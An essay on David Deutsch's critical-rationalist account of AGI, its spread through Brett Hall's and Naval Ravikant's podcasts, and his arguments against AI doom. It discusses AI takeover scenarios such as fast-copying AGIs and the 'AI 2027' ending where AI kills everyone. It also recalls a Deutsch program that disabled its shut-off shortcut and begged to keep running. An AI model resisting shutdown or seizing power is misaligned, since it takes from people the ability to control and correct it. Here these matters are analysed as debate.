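# David Deutsch's influence on critical rationalist thinking about AGI

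## What Deutsch argued about knowledge, people and AGI, 1997 to 2019

David Deutsch is a physicist at the University of Oxford and a founder of quantum computing, the study of computers that exploit quantum physics. The Royal Society credits him with laying the foundations of the field's theory (quoted in Deutsch 2016). General readers know him through two books, *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) and *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), which defend and extend the philosopher Karl Popper's (1902–1994) theory of knowledge. Popper's view, critical rationalism, is that knowledge grows when people guess at answers and criticise the guesses, never by proof or by accumulating support.

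Deutsch also applies this theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He uses the term for a program that can create new explanations on any subject, and he holds that such a program would be a person. Most AI companies use it for a system that matches people across most tasks. Deutsch thinks that AGI is possible, but that nobody yet knows how to write one because it requires a philosophical discovery that no one has made. Podcasters, writers and technologists who argue from his books now use this account to reject predictions that AI will kill or disempower humanity.

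### Conjecture, criticism and the case against induction

Deutsch, following Popper, argues that people make theories by rearranging and altering ideas they already have, and that observation then helps them choose among these guesses. Philosophers had long assumed that knowledge enters through the senses. John Locke, for example, compared the mind to white paper on which experience writes.

The guessing starts from what Popper called a problem, a clash between ideas. Deutsch gave an example to the investor Naval Ravikant and the podcaster Brett Hall in Naval's *The Deutsch Files II* (2024). The planet Mercury did not move quite as Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Astronomers could doubt the observations, suppose that an unseen planet was pulling on Mercury and look for it, or give up Newton's theory. Argument and observation ruled out the alternatives until Einstein's general relativity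 was the only good explanation left.

Popper and Deutsch deny that anyone learns by induction, the older account in which people derive general theories from repeated observations. On that account, the sun has risen every morning so far, so it will rise tomorrow, and each new sunrise makes the rule more probable. The usual objection is that past experiences don't logically entail anything about future ones, and nobody has found a usable "principle of induction" to fill the gap. Deutsch thinks this objection is too mild, because most of what science describes, such as the core of a star, is outside anyone's experience, and scientists often predict things that have never happened. For example, physicists correctly predicted the first nuclear explosion.

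His best-known example is the calendar. By the end of 1999 he had seen thousands of calendars, and the year on every one began with 19. Yet he expected to see 20 at midnight on 31 December, and nobody to see a 19 there again for some 17,000 years, because he understood how calendars work. Even the sunrise is a problem for the inductivist, since an astronaut in orbit may see one every ninety minutes. People also need a theory to decide what counts as a repetition, for example to know that the sun still rises on a cloudy morning and that a sunrise seen in a mirror is not a second sunrise.

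If no amount of evidence can justify a theory, then even the best theories may be wrong, a view called fallibilism. Deutsch does not find this gloomy, because people who expect mistakes in their best ideas look for them, and he thinks progress depends on that.

Modern defenders of learning from experience usually put their case in terms of probability. A Bayesian assigns each hypothesis a degree of confidence and revises that confidence by a fixed rule, Bayes' theorem, as evidence comes in. In his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch objects that the rule needs hypotheses to work on. He pictures an early human watching an elder cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling. To copy the elder, the learner must guess what the groove is for. Bayesian updating can refine that guess or choose it over a rival only after someone has thought of it.

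A more technical objection is the Popper–Miller theorem, which Popper and the philosopher David Miller published in 1983. Deutsch's own recent work on it is among the subjects of Mindscape's *David Deutsch on Science, Complexity, and Explanation*, an interview by the physicist Sean Carroll. Take a hypothesis h and some evidence e. Logically, h is equivalent to two statements together: "h or e" and "h or not e". The first follows from e, so anyone who learns e can be certain of it. The second is meant to hold whatever h adds to the evidence. On learning e, its probability changes by

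−(1 − P(h | e)) × (1 − P(e)),

which is never positive. Suppose someone rolls a fair die, h is "it is a six", and e is "it is even". Learning e raises the probability of a six from 1/6 to 1/3, which looks like support. But the probability of "a six or an odd number" falls from 2/3 to 1/3. All the apparent support went to the part of h that e already guaranteed. The algebra is sound. Philosophers dispute whether "h or not e" is the right way to isolate the part of a hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence, and a Bayesian who rejects that step can go on speaking of support.

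### What makes an explanation good

Infinitely many theories fit any set of observations, so we need some way to discard most of them. Popper famously asked that scientific theories be testable. Deutsch agrees, but thinks this requirement rules out far fewer theories than people suppose. In *The Fabric of Reality*, he gives the example of a theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. Anyone could test it, but nobody bothers, and rightly, because it doesn't explain how grass would cure a cold. Scientists reject the great majority of possible theories this way, without an experiment.

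In a thought experiment in the same book, an extraterrestrial gives humanity an oracle that can predict the outcome of any experiment but explains nothing. Engineers could enter the design of a spaceship and learn that it would explode on take-off, but they would still have to work out why. The oracle also could not have designed the spaceship. It would replace laboratories and test pilots, but people would still have to devise theories.

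Deutsch set out his own standard later, in a 2009 talk, *A new way to explain explanation*, and in the 2011 book. He argued that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that nobody can change its details without spoiling what it explains. His example is the seasons. In the Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is away in the underworld. The story would account for winter just as well if Demeter were angry instead, or if another god took her place. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half of the year. The tilt also explains why the noon sun is higher in summer, and it requires the two hemispheres to have opposite seasons. The Greeks could easily have changed their myth to fit the news that Australia is warm in December, but astronomers who found both hemispheres warm at once would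 have had to give up the tilt as the cause.

Deutsch's standard differs from the old advice to prefer simple theories, because a theory can be simple and still easy to vary. One participant in *David Deutsch*, an online discussion of the talk, equated the two and took "hard to vary" to mean "lacking unnecessary details". Another replied with the statement that everyone acts only in his own interest. It has no spare details, yet one can change it to "everyone is really an altruist" and explain the same behaviour. But Deutsch gives no way of measuring how hard an explanation is to vary, so applying the standard takes judgement. He applies it widely, telling the radio station KERA in 2011 that the search for such explanations also drives progress in art, morality and political philosophy.

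### From universal computers to artificial people

Deutsch drew the consequences for AI in "Creative Blocks", a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, which the Oxford Martin School also published in abridged form (2012). He starts from the universality of computation. In the 1930s the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that, given the right program, could carry out any computation that any other machine could. Deutsch treats universality as a fact about physics and says he proved it from quantum theory in the 1980s. In his version, a program on a general-purpose computer can imitate anything physical objects do, in as much detail as one likes, given enough time and memory. Since brains are physical objects, he concludes that some program can do everything a brain does, including thinking, and that AGI must therefore be possible.

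The philosopher John Searle objects that the computer may be just the latest metaphor for the mind, after the steam engine and the telegraph system. Deutsch replies that he is not making a comparison. He told Naval that a tree is not a general-purpose computer either, but a computer can still reproduce what the tree does, and the same holds for the brain whether or not it resembles a laptop. He adds that the physics could be wrong, in which case the argument fails too. For anyone who accepts current physics, though, the argument is the strongest part of his case.

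Being able to run any program leaves open which program to write. Deep Dish's *Book Review*, a blogger's long assessment of the 2011 book, points out that a hacked Game Boy can run any program too, but it does not write poetry. According to Deutsch, people can also create explanations. He illustrates the difference with campfires in an interview that Naval (2023) published as *David Deutsch*. Many species would benefit from making fires, but only ours ever has. Natural selection moves in steps, each of which must leave a living, working organism, and half a campfire is useless. The bombardier beetle, by contrast, could evolve a spray of boiling water because squirting cold water at an enemy already helps a little and warmer water helps more. A person can work out how to make a campfire by going through any number of ideas that would not have worked.

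Deutsch defines a person as a universal explainer, a being that can create and understand any explanation that can be understood. He regards this ability as all or nothing, and infers that no other mind could surpass ours in kind.

This step is less secure than the one before it. Universality of computation means that a person with enough time, paper and patience could carry out the steps of any program, but it doesn't follow that the person would understand the result. Deutsch supports this further claim by arguing that positing some more powerful way of creating knowledge is like appealing to the supernatural. His argument rests on a judgement about which explanations are good, not on a theorem of computer science. Deep Dish, a sympathetic reader, also finds the claim hard to reconcile with research on differences in human intelligence.

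Under Deutsch's definition, a program that creates explanations by conjecture and criticism is a person. He argues that denying it personhood because it runs on silicon would be a form of racism, and he concludes that AGIs would have rights.

In 2012 Deutsch wrote that the field of AGI had made no progress in six decades, and he blamed bad philosophy. He argued that researchers who think minds extract theories from experience will try to build machines that do so, and will fail because no mind works like that. In his view, they cannot say what the program is supposed to do until they take Popper seriously. Yet he thought a single idea might be enough. Humans can create explanations and apes cannot, so he reasoned that the recipe must lie in the small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees. This inference is shaky. The genetic difference shows how little one would have to add to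 a chimpanzee, but a computer might need much more, because no program in 2012 had a chimpanzee's abilities to build on.

### Why a testable goal will not do

Programmers normally specify what counts as a correct output and test for it. In the full *Aeon* essay, Deutsch asks what this would mean for a program meant to explain dark matter, the unseen mass that astronomers infer from the motions of galaxies. If the programmers could list the acceptable explanations in advance, they would have created the program's answer themselves, and it would not be new.

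The 2019 essay extends the argument to training, using chess engines as an example. An engine searches a finite tree of possible continuations for one that ends in checkmate or, failing that, a draw. The tree is far too large to search in full, and Deutsch writes that every improvement since Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the search more narrowly to the branches likely to lead to that goal. This oversimplifies the history. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, owed much of its strength to its speed of around 200 million positions a second. But Deutsch's argument doesn't depend on the history, because no chess engine, fast or selective, considers whether winning is worthwhile.

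An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also refuse to play, abandon a winning line mid-game because another looked more interesting, or make up a new game. In Deutsch's view, a chess engine plays well because its designers have excluded such options. That is why he told Naval that AI was improving but, if anything, in the opposite direction from AGI.

Deutsch concludes that anyone who wants to create an AGI must give up defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. He thinks creating one would be more like bringing up a child, and that a stream of rewards and punishments from outside would poison its thinking as it does a child's. His argument combines the moral claim that it is wrong to force a thinking being into a single purpose with the technical claim that training towards a goal cannot produce a thinking being. The moral claim applies only once such a being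 exists, and someone could accept it while doubting the technical claim.

Disobedience matters to Deutsch for the same reason. He notes that introductory textbooks describe the computer as a TOM (Totally Obedient Moron), and says an AGI would be a DATA (Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application). He does not count mere refusal as disobedience. Decades ago he wrote a home-computer program that disabled the shortcut for switching it off and begged the user to leave it running, but it was only doing what he had programmed it to do. He told Naval he would be impressed if a program built for chess said it preferred checkers when nobody had told it about checkers.

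So the mark of thought is a refusal that nobody programmed, and an observer has to know much about a program's origins to recognise one. Deutsch admits that this is hard to test. He goes further in the 2019 essay, where he imagines a school that teaches disobedience and examines pupils on it at the end of term, presumably with extra credit for those who stay away. He expects that any testing during the making of an AGI would risk harm.

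### Is creativity a kind of search?

Some early readers of "Creative Blocks" objected that creativity is just search, made efficient by experience with similar problems. A program could generate hypotheses about dark matter at random, work out what each implies, and discard those that conflict with the data. This would be hopelessly slow, but they argued that speeding it up was an engineering problem that required no new philosophy. They also answered Deutsch's calendar example. A machine that had seen only years beginning with 19 would predict another 19, but one that had also learned how numbers run would predict 2000. In their view, Deutsch had refuted only a very crude form of induction. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff had long before described a far more capable one, which considers every hypothesis a computer could express and weighs each by its simplicity and its fit with the data.

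The point about the calendar is good. Deutsch can reply that the schooling consists of explanations that somebody had to create, but that does not show that a statistical learner could never arrive at them. The slogan about search is weaker because, as other readers pointed out, one could equally define sculpture as a search for a pleasing arrangement of atoms, which would be true but would not help a sculptor. Solomonoff's method has a similar problem, since no computer can carry it out in full.

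In 2019 Deutsch accepted that a person's quest for understanding is, "in the broadest sense", a search through a space of ideas too large to exhaust. But he argued that the search has no predetermined objective, because objectives are themselves ideas that people create and revise. Years earlier he had seen a contrasting case at a lecture about robots that learned to walk by a process modelled on evolution. The robots found ways of walking that their makers had not foreseen, and the makers called this creativity. Deutsch told Naval that he had wondered what the robots would be doing in a year or two, and realised they would do nothing new unless a graduate student thought of it.

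This is a real difference between people and the programs Deutsch was discussing, and it remains even if we describe what both do as search. But it may not rule out training as a route to AGI. Deutsch says little about what creativity is, and Deep Dish complains that it serves as a black box into which his admirers can put anything a machine has not yet done. Without a theory of how a mind forms its own objectives, it is hard to be sure that training towards a fixed objective could never produce such a mind.

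Evolution is an awkward case because natural selection produced people even though it favours whatever gene variants spread best, regardless of understanding. Deutsch does not claim that this could happen only once. He considers evolving an AGI from a population of ape-like AIs in a virtual world, but objects that if it succeeded, it would be the most immoral experiment in history, because nobody knows how to achieve that result without vast suffering. He also doubts that anyone could run the experiment yet, since organisms in simulated evolution improve for a while and then stop, whereas living things go on branching into new species.

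## How Brett Hall, Naval Ravikant and others spread the ideas

*The Beginning of Infinity* is not easy to read. In *Nullius in Verba* (2021), a two-minute podcast episode, Naval Ravikant says that Deutsch wrote the book for other physicists and philosophers. Ravikant and Brett Hall have spent years explaining it to a wider audience, and their recordings spread Deutsch's view of AI among people in technology.

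### Reading the books aloud

Hall had wanted to be an astronomer. He picked up *The Fabric of Reality* in a bookshop and found that its first chapter put into words what he hoped to get from his studies. In December 2018 he began discussing Deutsch's second book chapter by chapter on *ToKCast*, short for "Theory of Knowledge-Cast", which he intended as a companion to the book. He works through it slowly, reading passages aloud and stopping to explain them, add examples or answer people who he thinks have misunderstood. Hall (2020) spent five episodes, released between February and July of that year, on the chapter about quantum theory's many universes.

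Deutsch was a guest on episode 100 of Brett Hall's podcast, *ToKCast*, an 86-minute conversation released in December 2021. By July 2026 the podcast had reached episode 263, which covers the thirteenth chapter of *The Fabric of Reality* in an hour and a half. Its episodes include interviews, livestreams and many replies to other people's podcasts.

AI came up on ToKCast as early as April 2019, in an episode on free will. The podcast covered it far more in 2025, when Hall devoted five episodes to a forecast called "AI 2027". That year he also gave a talk titled "OK Doomer!" to trainee surgeons in Sydney. His free book, *The Farthest Reaches*, applies Deutsch's idea of the universal explainer to IQ, immigration and mental illness as well as to AI. If an AI result led Hall to doubt the idea, he would also have to rethink much of what he says about those other subjects.

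### Naval and the AI researchers

Naval co-founded AngelList, a platform for investing in start-ups, and has put money into more than a hundred companies, including Twitter and Uber. He first read *The Beginning of Infinity* about a decade before he began promoting it. He explains in *The Beginning of Infinity, Part 1* (2021) that he later reread it, stopping at every idea that was new to him, and found that it changed how he thought. He looked for help online and came across Hall's podcast.

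Hall and Naval discussed the book on the audio app Clubhouse on 16 February 2021. From March, Naval released their conversations in short episodes, which he collected into two long ones that July and December. He interviewed Deutsch in February 2023, appeared with him on Tim Ferriss's podcast in March, and published a second interview, which Hall joined, in August. The three then recorded *The Deutsch Files*. Its first three parts came out in January and February 2024, and a fourth followed in October.

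Naval tells people to start with the first three chapters of *The Beginning of Infinity*, because they are easy to follow and overturn more of what readers take for granted than almost any other book he knows. He also tells them to reread. He said in 2021 that everybody in his social circle owned the book and many claimed to have read it, but "very few have gotten it".

Ravikant recommended Deutsch's books mainly for reasons other than AGI. In *David Deutsch and Naval Ravikant*, an episode of Tim Ferriss's podcast, he called them the two most important books he had read, and said they had improved his decisions and given him a more honest view of the world. When AGI came up, he asked to leave it until later, treating it as the popular part of the discussion rather than the timeless part.

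He did use the books against AI researchers, though. In *The Beginning of Infinity, Part 2* (2021), he said that the "artificial general intelligence crew" was wrong to expect intelligence from more computing power, because nobody knows what makes people creative. His example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He said that the people impressed by its tweets were picking out the good ones themselves. He suggested asking the model why its statement was true, and expected that it would fail to give a coherent answer.

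By February 2023 Naval was having this argument regularly in Silicon Valley. He told Deutsch that his opponents thought only a few physicists produced "good explanations", and that a machine could think like an ordinary person without producing any. He would reply that a short conversation with the program would show it had no model of what it was talking about. He said this stopped his opponents, but did not say it changed their minds.

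The follow-up question was a reasonable test of GPT-3, but an objection based on it fails once a better program answers correctly, and Deutsch's own case doesn't depend on that test. Naval's opponents also had a fair point about physicists. If every person is a universal explainer, defenders of that idea should be able to point to examples in ordinary conversation. Naval saw this, and a year later he asked Deutsch for more down-to-earth examples, because people kept assuming that "creativity" meant Einstein. Deutsch's first answer was the Manhattan skyline, which no natural process could have produced.

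In *The Deutsch Files I*, Naval relayed a forecast he had heard from some top AI researchers that AGI would arrive in five to ten years, and superintelligence five to ten years after that. Deutsch replied that superintelligence in their sense could not exist. He added that he used ChatGPT many times a day and found it incredibly useful. His followers disagree with the AI companies mostly about what the products are, and much less about whether they work.

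### Children as the model for AGIs

Naval says that many people with no particular interest in physics or the theory of knowledge came to Deutsch's work through Taking Children Seriously. Deutsch has long argued for this philosophy of raising children without coercion.

The philosophy follows from the theory of knowledge. If nobody can put ideas directly into a mind, a child has to create each idea afresh to learn it. Deutsch thinks schools work against this by design, because they aim to teach obedience and to pass on existing theories unchanged. A school that fully succeeded would produce people no better than the last generation. He wants parents to keep offering things, warning and arguing, and described the arrangement as "coercion off, not interaction off".

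In *The Deutsch Files III* (2024), Naval, who has young children, objected that some mistakes are irreversible, and said he would use force if he could not talk a child out of taking fentanyl. Deutsch answered that drugs are already a notorious problem in a society that allows adults unlimited force to keep children away from them, so anyone who raises the objection also needs a theory that treating children as people would make matters worse. This answer doesn't settle much, because we can't infer how many children would take drugs without the use of force from the fact that some take them despite it.

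Naval's second objection was that young brains learn more easily, so a child who misses mathematics or music early may lose the chance. Deutsch was willing to believe that the brain's hardware works better in youth, but he thought this was irrelevant, because a child whose parent wants them to play the piano may want to use that capacity for something else.

This is why Deutsch compares creating an AGI to bringing up a child. He counts an AGI as a person, so he thinks it would be a slave unless it owned the computer it ran on. The economist Tyler Cowen (2021) had already discussed a possible AI slave rebellion with him. Naval asked what would happen if such a mind copied itself a billion times. Deutsch expected no explosion. Two copies on one machine would each get half the memory and half the processing time, and a copy on a new machine would have to pay for that machine. Voting would need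 new rules, but children and recent immigrants already have human rights without a vote, and he thought "a bit of goodwill" would resolve the rest.

This picture assumes a lot about what an AGI would want. Deutsch describes a child as a mind that is trying to join our culture and for which failing to join would be a disaster. But a child depends on its parents for years and shares their biology. A program might do neither, so the comparison with children can't show that it would want to join us.

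### What changed in the retelling

*The Deutsch Files III* opens with Hall complaining about a journalist's Twitter post that quoted Deutsch as saying, "Popper proves AI can't be super intelligent." Hall asks Deutsch whether he ever said this. "No, of course not," Deutsch replies. He says that he would not appeal to Popper's authority, that he cannot recall Popper writing about AI, and that he thinks it impossible to prove anything about AGI while nobody has a theory of it.

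The quotation was false, but its conclusion was close to Deutsch's own. A month earlier, in the first of the *Files*, he had argued from universality that superintelligence "can't possibly exist". One step of that argument is open to serious doubt, but the false quotation presented the argument as a theorem with a famous name attached. A listener could easily make that mistake when Deutsch himself states the conclusion with such certainty.

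Deutsch's interviewers also sometimes overstated his claims, and he corrected them. Naval wanted to put to rest "once and for all" the notion that creativity is just mixing existing ideas. Deutsch told him that only the word "just" was false. People do combine old ideas, and they are also made of atoms, but neither fact explains a skyscraper. This matters for AI because showing that a program recombines what it has read does not show that it creates nothing.

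An even more important difference concerns progress. In 2021 Hall summed up the worldview by saying that progress is inevitable as long as we have good explanations. When Naval raised the subject in 2023, Deutsch declined to promise that people would create the knowledge they need. "We may destroy ourselves," he said, or overlook an obvious solution. He claims only that we are able to create that knowledge, which someone worried about AI could accept without becoming less worried.

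### The wider network, and where it disagrees

Other people took up the ideas without Naval's help. "Creative Blocks" led Bruce Nielson to return to university to study AI, and he re-examined the essay a decade later. He also interviewed Deutsch for *Episode 100* of *The Theory of Anything*. The programme notes describe him as "fan-boying", but he also asked some awkward questions. One was whether it was rational to wear a mask during the Covid pandemic, when there was too little data to test theories severely and people had to decide anyway.

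Deutsch had told Ferriss that he spent the pandemic tweeting "Nobody knows" at people who were shouting at each other, and that many different policies were reasonable. That is honest, but it doesn't help anyone choose a policy. Most people who think about risk would use probabilities to choose, but Deutsch's followers distrust them as a guide to which theories are true. AI policy raises the same problem, since governments and companies also have to act before anyone has a good explanation of what is coming.

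Hall and Naval differ over what language models do. Naval described GPT-3's output as "brilliant Bayesian reasoning" and thinks that all animals except humans reason this way too. Hall has since devoted an episode to arguing that deep learning, the technique behind these models, is not inductive. His position fits Popper better, because if induction never happens, machines can't be doing it either. But it leaves him to explain how a program adjusted only to predict text can answer questions it has not seen.

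The network is also older than the podcasts. One commenter on *Misc raw responses to a tract of Critical Rationalism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, where many people worry about AI risk, calls Deutsch "my mentor" and says he has run discussion forums on these ideas since before LessWrong existed. He complains that he never got clear answers about induction on LessWrong. The complaint from the LessWrong side was that critical rationalists hold their opinions too strongly.

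More recently, Deutsch's followers have gained an organisation, the Conjecture Institute, a non-profit in Massachusetts that published four books and recruited sixteen fellows in its first fifteen months. Its president is the writer Logan Chipkin, Hall is its "Ambassador", and its advisers include Deutsch and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. One of the fellows, Carlos De la Guardia, appeared on an earlier podcast of Chipkin's as an "amateur AGI researcher". Another runs an Arabic channel that covers *The Beginning of Infinity* in depth, according to the Institute's 2026 podcast notes. In 2025 the Institute hosted Rat Fest, the fourth in a series of philosophy conferences in Philadelphia.

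### How much influence?

The most prominent tribute came from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published by his firm a16z in October 2023, ends with a passage in "the words of David Deutsch" that begins "We have a duty to be optimistic." The manifesto also lists "existential risk" among the names of a campaign "against technology and against life", so Andreessen was citing Deutsch in support of one side of the argument about AI.

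The duty to be optimistic is Popper's phrase. Deutsch credits him in a passage that New York Moves printed, and Deutsch's original sentence included the words "to paraphrase Popper". Andreessen's version omits those words. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also omitted them when he quoted the sentence, as Quote Differ's *Eric Schmidt misquotes David Deutsch, omits Popper attribution* points out.

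The tribute also does not show that Andreessen accepts Deutsch's account of AGI, since Deutsch is one of more than fifty "patron saints" in the manifesto. The others include Ray Kurzweil, who has predicted for decades that machines will far surpass human intelligence, and an anonymous account called "bayeslord". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also admires *The Beginning of Infinity*, but his company is trying to build AGI by methods that Deutsch says cannot work. Readers can accept the book's claim that problems are soluble without accepting anything it says about minds.

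The evidence for influence on individuals is better. Naval has described in detail how the book changed his thinking, Nielson changed what he studied, and a few writers say they stopped believing in AI doom because of Deutsch's arguments. The ideas also have an audience, since CEO Interviews' page on the Clubhouse conversation (2021) lists about 25,000 views for one re-upload. That is respectable for an hour of philosophy, but it doesn't show how many viewers agreed.

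No survey seems to have measured how many people in the AI industry hold Deutsch's view of AGI, or how many held it before the podcasts. Naval's reports suggest it remained a minority view among the people building AI systems. In 2024, after arguing with them for at least two years, he was still hearing that AGI was five to ten years away.

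## The case against AI doom, 2019 to 2026

Deutsch wrote in 2019 that AGIs "could be very dangerous—exactly as humans are". But he denies that they would bring a new kind of danger, or that controlling them would keep us safe.

People who expect AI doom usually argue in four steps, which Deep Dish lays out in "Why I am No Longer an AI Doomer" (2025), and Deutsch and his followers have an answer to each. The first step is that AGI may be only months or years away. The second is that the human brain is not the upper limit of intelligence, so a machine could be as far above us as we are above insects. The third is that an AGI could reach that level quickly by improving itself, and the fourth is that nobody has a reliable way to make its goals compatible with human survival.

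### Could a mind be to us as we are to insects?

Deutsch starts from the universality of computation. If the brain is a universal computer, minds can differ only in their programs, speed and memory. People can acquire new programs by learning and add speed and memory with machines, so he concludes that humans can think anything an AGI can.

The British astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers in *The Beginning of Infinity* that if we lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. The LessWrong post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces the passage. Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* explains his argument for the case where we lack something else. He argues that anything we could never understand would still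 affect things we do understand, so a limit in one area would spoil our explanations in all the others. If relativity were closed to us, for example, we could not properly explain the orbits of the planets either.

That goes too far, since astronomers explained most of the planets' motion long before relativity. One commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* also doubted that more hardware means more understanding. He wrote that he could build an enormous computer that simulated a human brain exactly and still not understand the brain.

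Even if Deutsch is right, an AGI might not need a different kind of mind to defeat us. The Spaniards who conquered Mexico had the same kind of mind as the people they conquered. A program that thought a thousand times faster than a person, or ran as a million copies working closely together, might win a conflict before anyone could catch up.

Deutsch calls the worry about faster hardware a fallacy, because the same hardware will speed up human thought. He told Dwarkesh Patel, in *AI, America, Fun, & Bayes* (2022), that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than the brain, we can use it to think just as fast. Patel, a podcaster who has written an essay against Deutsch's view of AI, doubted that anyone could expand a brain so easily. The claim Patel doubted seems to me the weakest point in Deutsch's reply.

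A program can run faster as soon as someone installs a faster chip, but nobody yet knows how to speed up a brain. Deutsch shows that people could close this gap in speed, but he gives no reason to expect them to do it in time.

Deutsch's reply about copies is better. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued that nobody could punish an AGI, because it could always restore itself from a backup. Deutsch answers that the cost of hardware would limit copying, and that courts could fine an AGI much as they fine people. He compares an AGI that copies itself to escape justice with a gangster boss who sends minions to take the blame, a problem the law already has ways to handle. These limits would slow an AGI down, but a copy that earned more than its hardware cost could pay for the next one, and no copy would need twenty years to grow up.

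Deutsch also doubts that an AGI could improve itself explosively. He discussed this with the psychologist Steven Pinker in December 2023, in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Pinker argued that knowledge has to come from exploring the world, and that a clinical trial cannot be rushed. Deutsch agreed that better hardware would require experiments, which fast thinking could not make instantaneous.

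In an exchange that appears in Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, Vaden and Ben Chugg, hosts of the Popper-sympathetic podcast *Increments*, disagreed about how much this helps. Vaden said that a person with a supercomputer is already much like the AGI that people fear, since both must wait for laboratory results. Chugg replied that most creative thinking still happens in people's heads, at "the speed of meat". Deep Dish sided with Chugg, and added that a good Popperian should expect an AGI to do a lot before it needed an experiment. Deutsch's own example of the grass cure supports this, because scientists reject most theories by argument alone.

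Patel also pressed Deutsch on differences between people. He cited a survey that put more than a fifth of American adults at the lowest level of literacy, and studies in which identical twins raised apart had very similar IQs. Deutsch attributed the literacy gap to culture and interest. Hall would like to speak Mandarin, he said, but will never want it enough to learn it. Deutsch suggested that the twins' parents might be responding unconsciously to some trait that nobody has identified. An unidentified trait could account for almost any result, so this is a poor explanation by Deutsch's own standard. If he is right, though, people with the same universal ability still end up knowing and doing very different things, so sharing that ability with an AGI would not guarantee that we kept up with it.

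### Can anyone forecast the growth of knowledge?

Deutsch and Hall take their objection to AI forecasts from Popper, who set it out in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). It runs roughly as follows:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict today what people will discover only tomorrow, because anyone who could state the discovery would already have made it.
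3. So nobody can predict the course of history, in so far as it depends on new knowledge.

Deutsch uses the word "prophecy" for predictions that ignore this limit. Hall applies the charge to "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario by a team led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It describes month by month how AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and automates the economy within a year or two. In one of its two endings, AI then kills everyone. In Hall's view, the team could not know which ideas such a machine would require, and so could not know when anyone would have them. Predicting a later date would not help, since it would still mean assuming that someone will have the ideas by then.

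Popper's argument is sound within its scope, but he did not think it ruled out all forecasting. He allowed predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. One can also forecast how well machines will do something without knowing how they will do it. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote the blog post "What 2026 Looks Like". Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, judges it right about nearly everything, though he is hardly neutral, since he helped write "AI 2027". The misses he lists include US limits on chip exports to China and AI's first victory over people at the board game Diplomacy. Both came in 2022, about two years earlier than Kokotajlo had expected.

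Deutsch told Pinker that extrapolating a trend can be a kind of explanatory knowledge, "at least in some cases". A trend may show roughly when to expect AGI if it would come from more of what AI companies already do. But if AGI requires a philosophical discovery, no trend in test scores can show when someone will make that discovery. So Popper's argument defeats "AI 2027" only if Deutsch's separate claim that present methods cannot lead to AGI is also true.

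*AI 2027* also claimed less than Hall's charge suggests. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. They thought a specific hypothesis was worth working out even if it was unlikely to come true. The timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when they began writing, and he later moved that estimate to 2028, according to Zvi's *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. A Popperian might be expected to welcome both a bold guess with dates attached and the authors' willingness to revise it under criticism.

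The objection also applies to anyone who is confident that AGI is far away. *AGI Isn't Close*, an essay that one of Deutsch's followers entered for a prize on AI forecasts, dismissed the fear of AGI as induction and "prophecy", but its own title is a forecast about undiscovered knowledge. Deutsch was more careful when he told Pinker that AGI was a very long way off. He added "I would guess", and said he thought so because he saw no sign of it. But if a single idea might be enough to produce AGI, as he wrote in 2012, we shouldn't expect much warning.

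Deutsch also rejects attempts to put a probability on doom because he thinks anyone who names a figure, even one in a million, has lost the argument. The other side will reply that this is far too high a risk of ending civilisation and that no precaution is excessive. He would rather discuss what would happen if somebody built a particular machine. Pinker was more receptive to such estimates. He pointed out that forecasters who attach probabilities to their expectations regularly beat pundits with big ideas, though he agreed that where ignorance is great enough, people are just picking numbers.

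### Would a better mind have better morals?

One argument against AI doom is that an AGI far more advanced than us should also be morally better. Deutsch thinks that people improve their morals as they improve their physics, by proposing explanations and criticising them, and a mind able to do one can do the other. Deep Dish used this argument to dismiss the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns the planet into them.

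Many philosophers would object that we can never learn what we ought to do from facts about the world. Deutsch agrees that facts don't logically entail moral conclusions, but replies that they can count against a moral explanation. If a slave had written a bestselling book, it would not have disproved the claim that some people were meant to be slaves, but it would have cast doubt on the account of black people that slavery's defenders relied on.

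Bostrom's side relies on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Pinker defended a version of it against Deutsch, although he draws the opposite lesson about danger. He said that what a system tries to achieve is separate from how well it computes, so a powerful computer could serve us forever without minding. Deutsch answered that someone in 1900 who wanted plentiful electricity could not have known that the answer lay in the uranium atom, and that a machine whose designers had ruled out such thoughts would never have found it. Pinker granted that the machine would need freedom to think about anything, but asked why it would also need freedom to choose its goals. Deutsch replied that to decide which lines of research to pursue, it would need values it could change.

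He may be right, but a mind that can change its values could change them for the worse. The psychologist Lance Bush, replying to Deep Dish, asked why criticism should lead everyone to the same morals when it would not lead them to the same favourite colour. Another reader pointed out that a paperclip-making AI could explain its reasons well.

Deutsch's own account of history is a further difficulty. He believes that prehistoric people had the same mental potential as we do, yet lived for hundreds of thousands of years in cultures that crushed new ideas and were, in his words, "monstrously inhuman". Deep Dish's readers raised a modern example, factory farming, in which universal explainers have bred and killed enormous numbers of animals. If moral progress can be this slow, an AGI could do a lot of harm before it improved.

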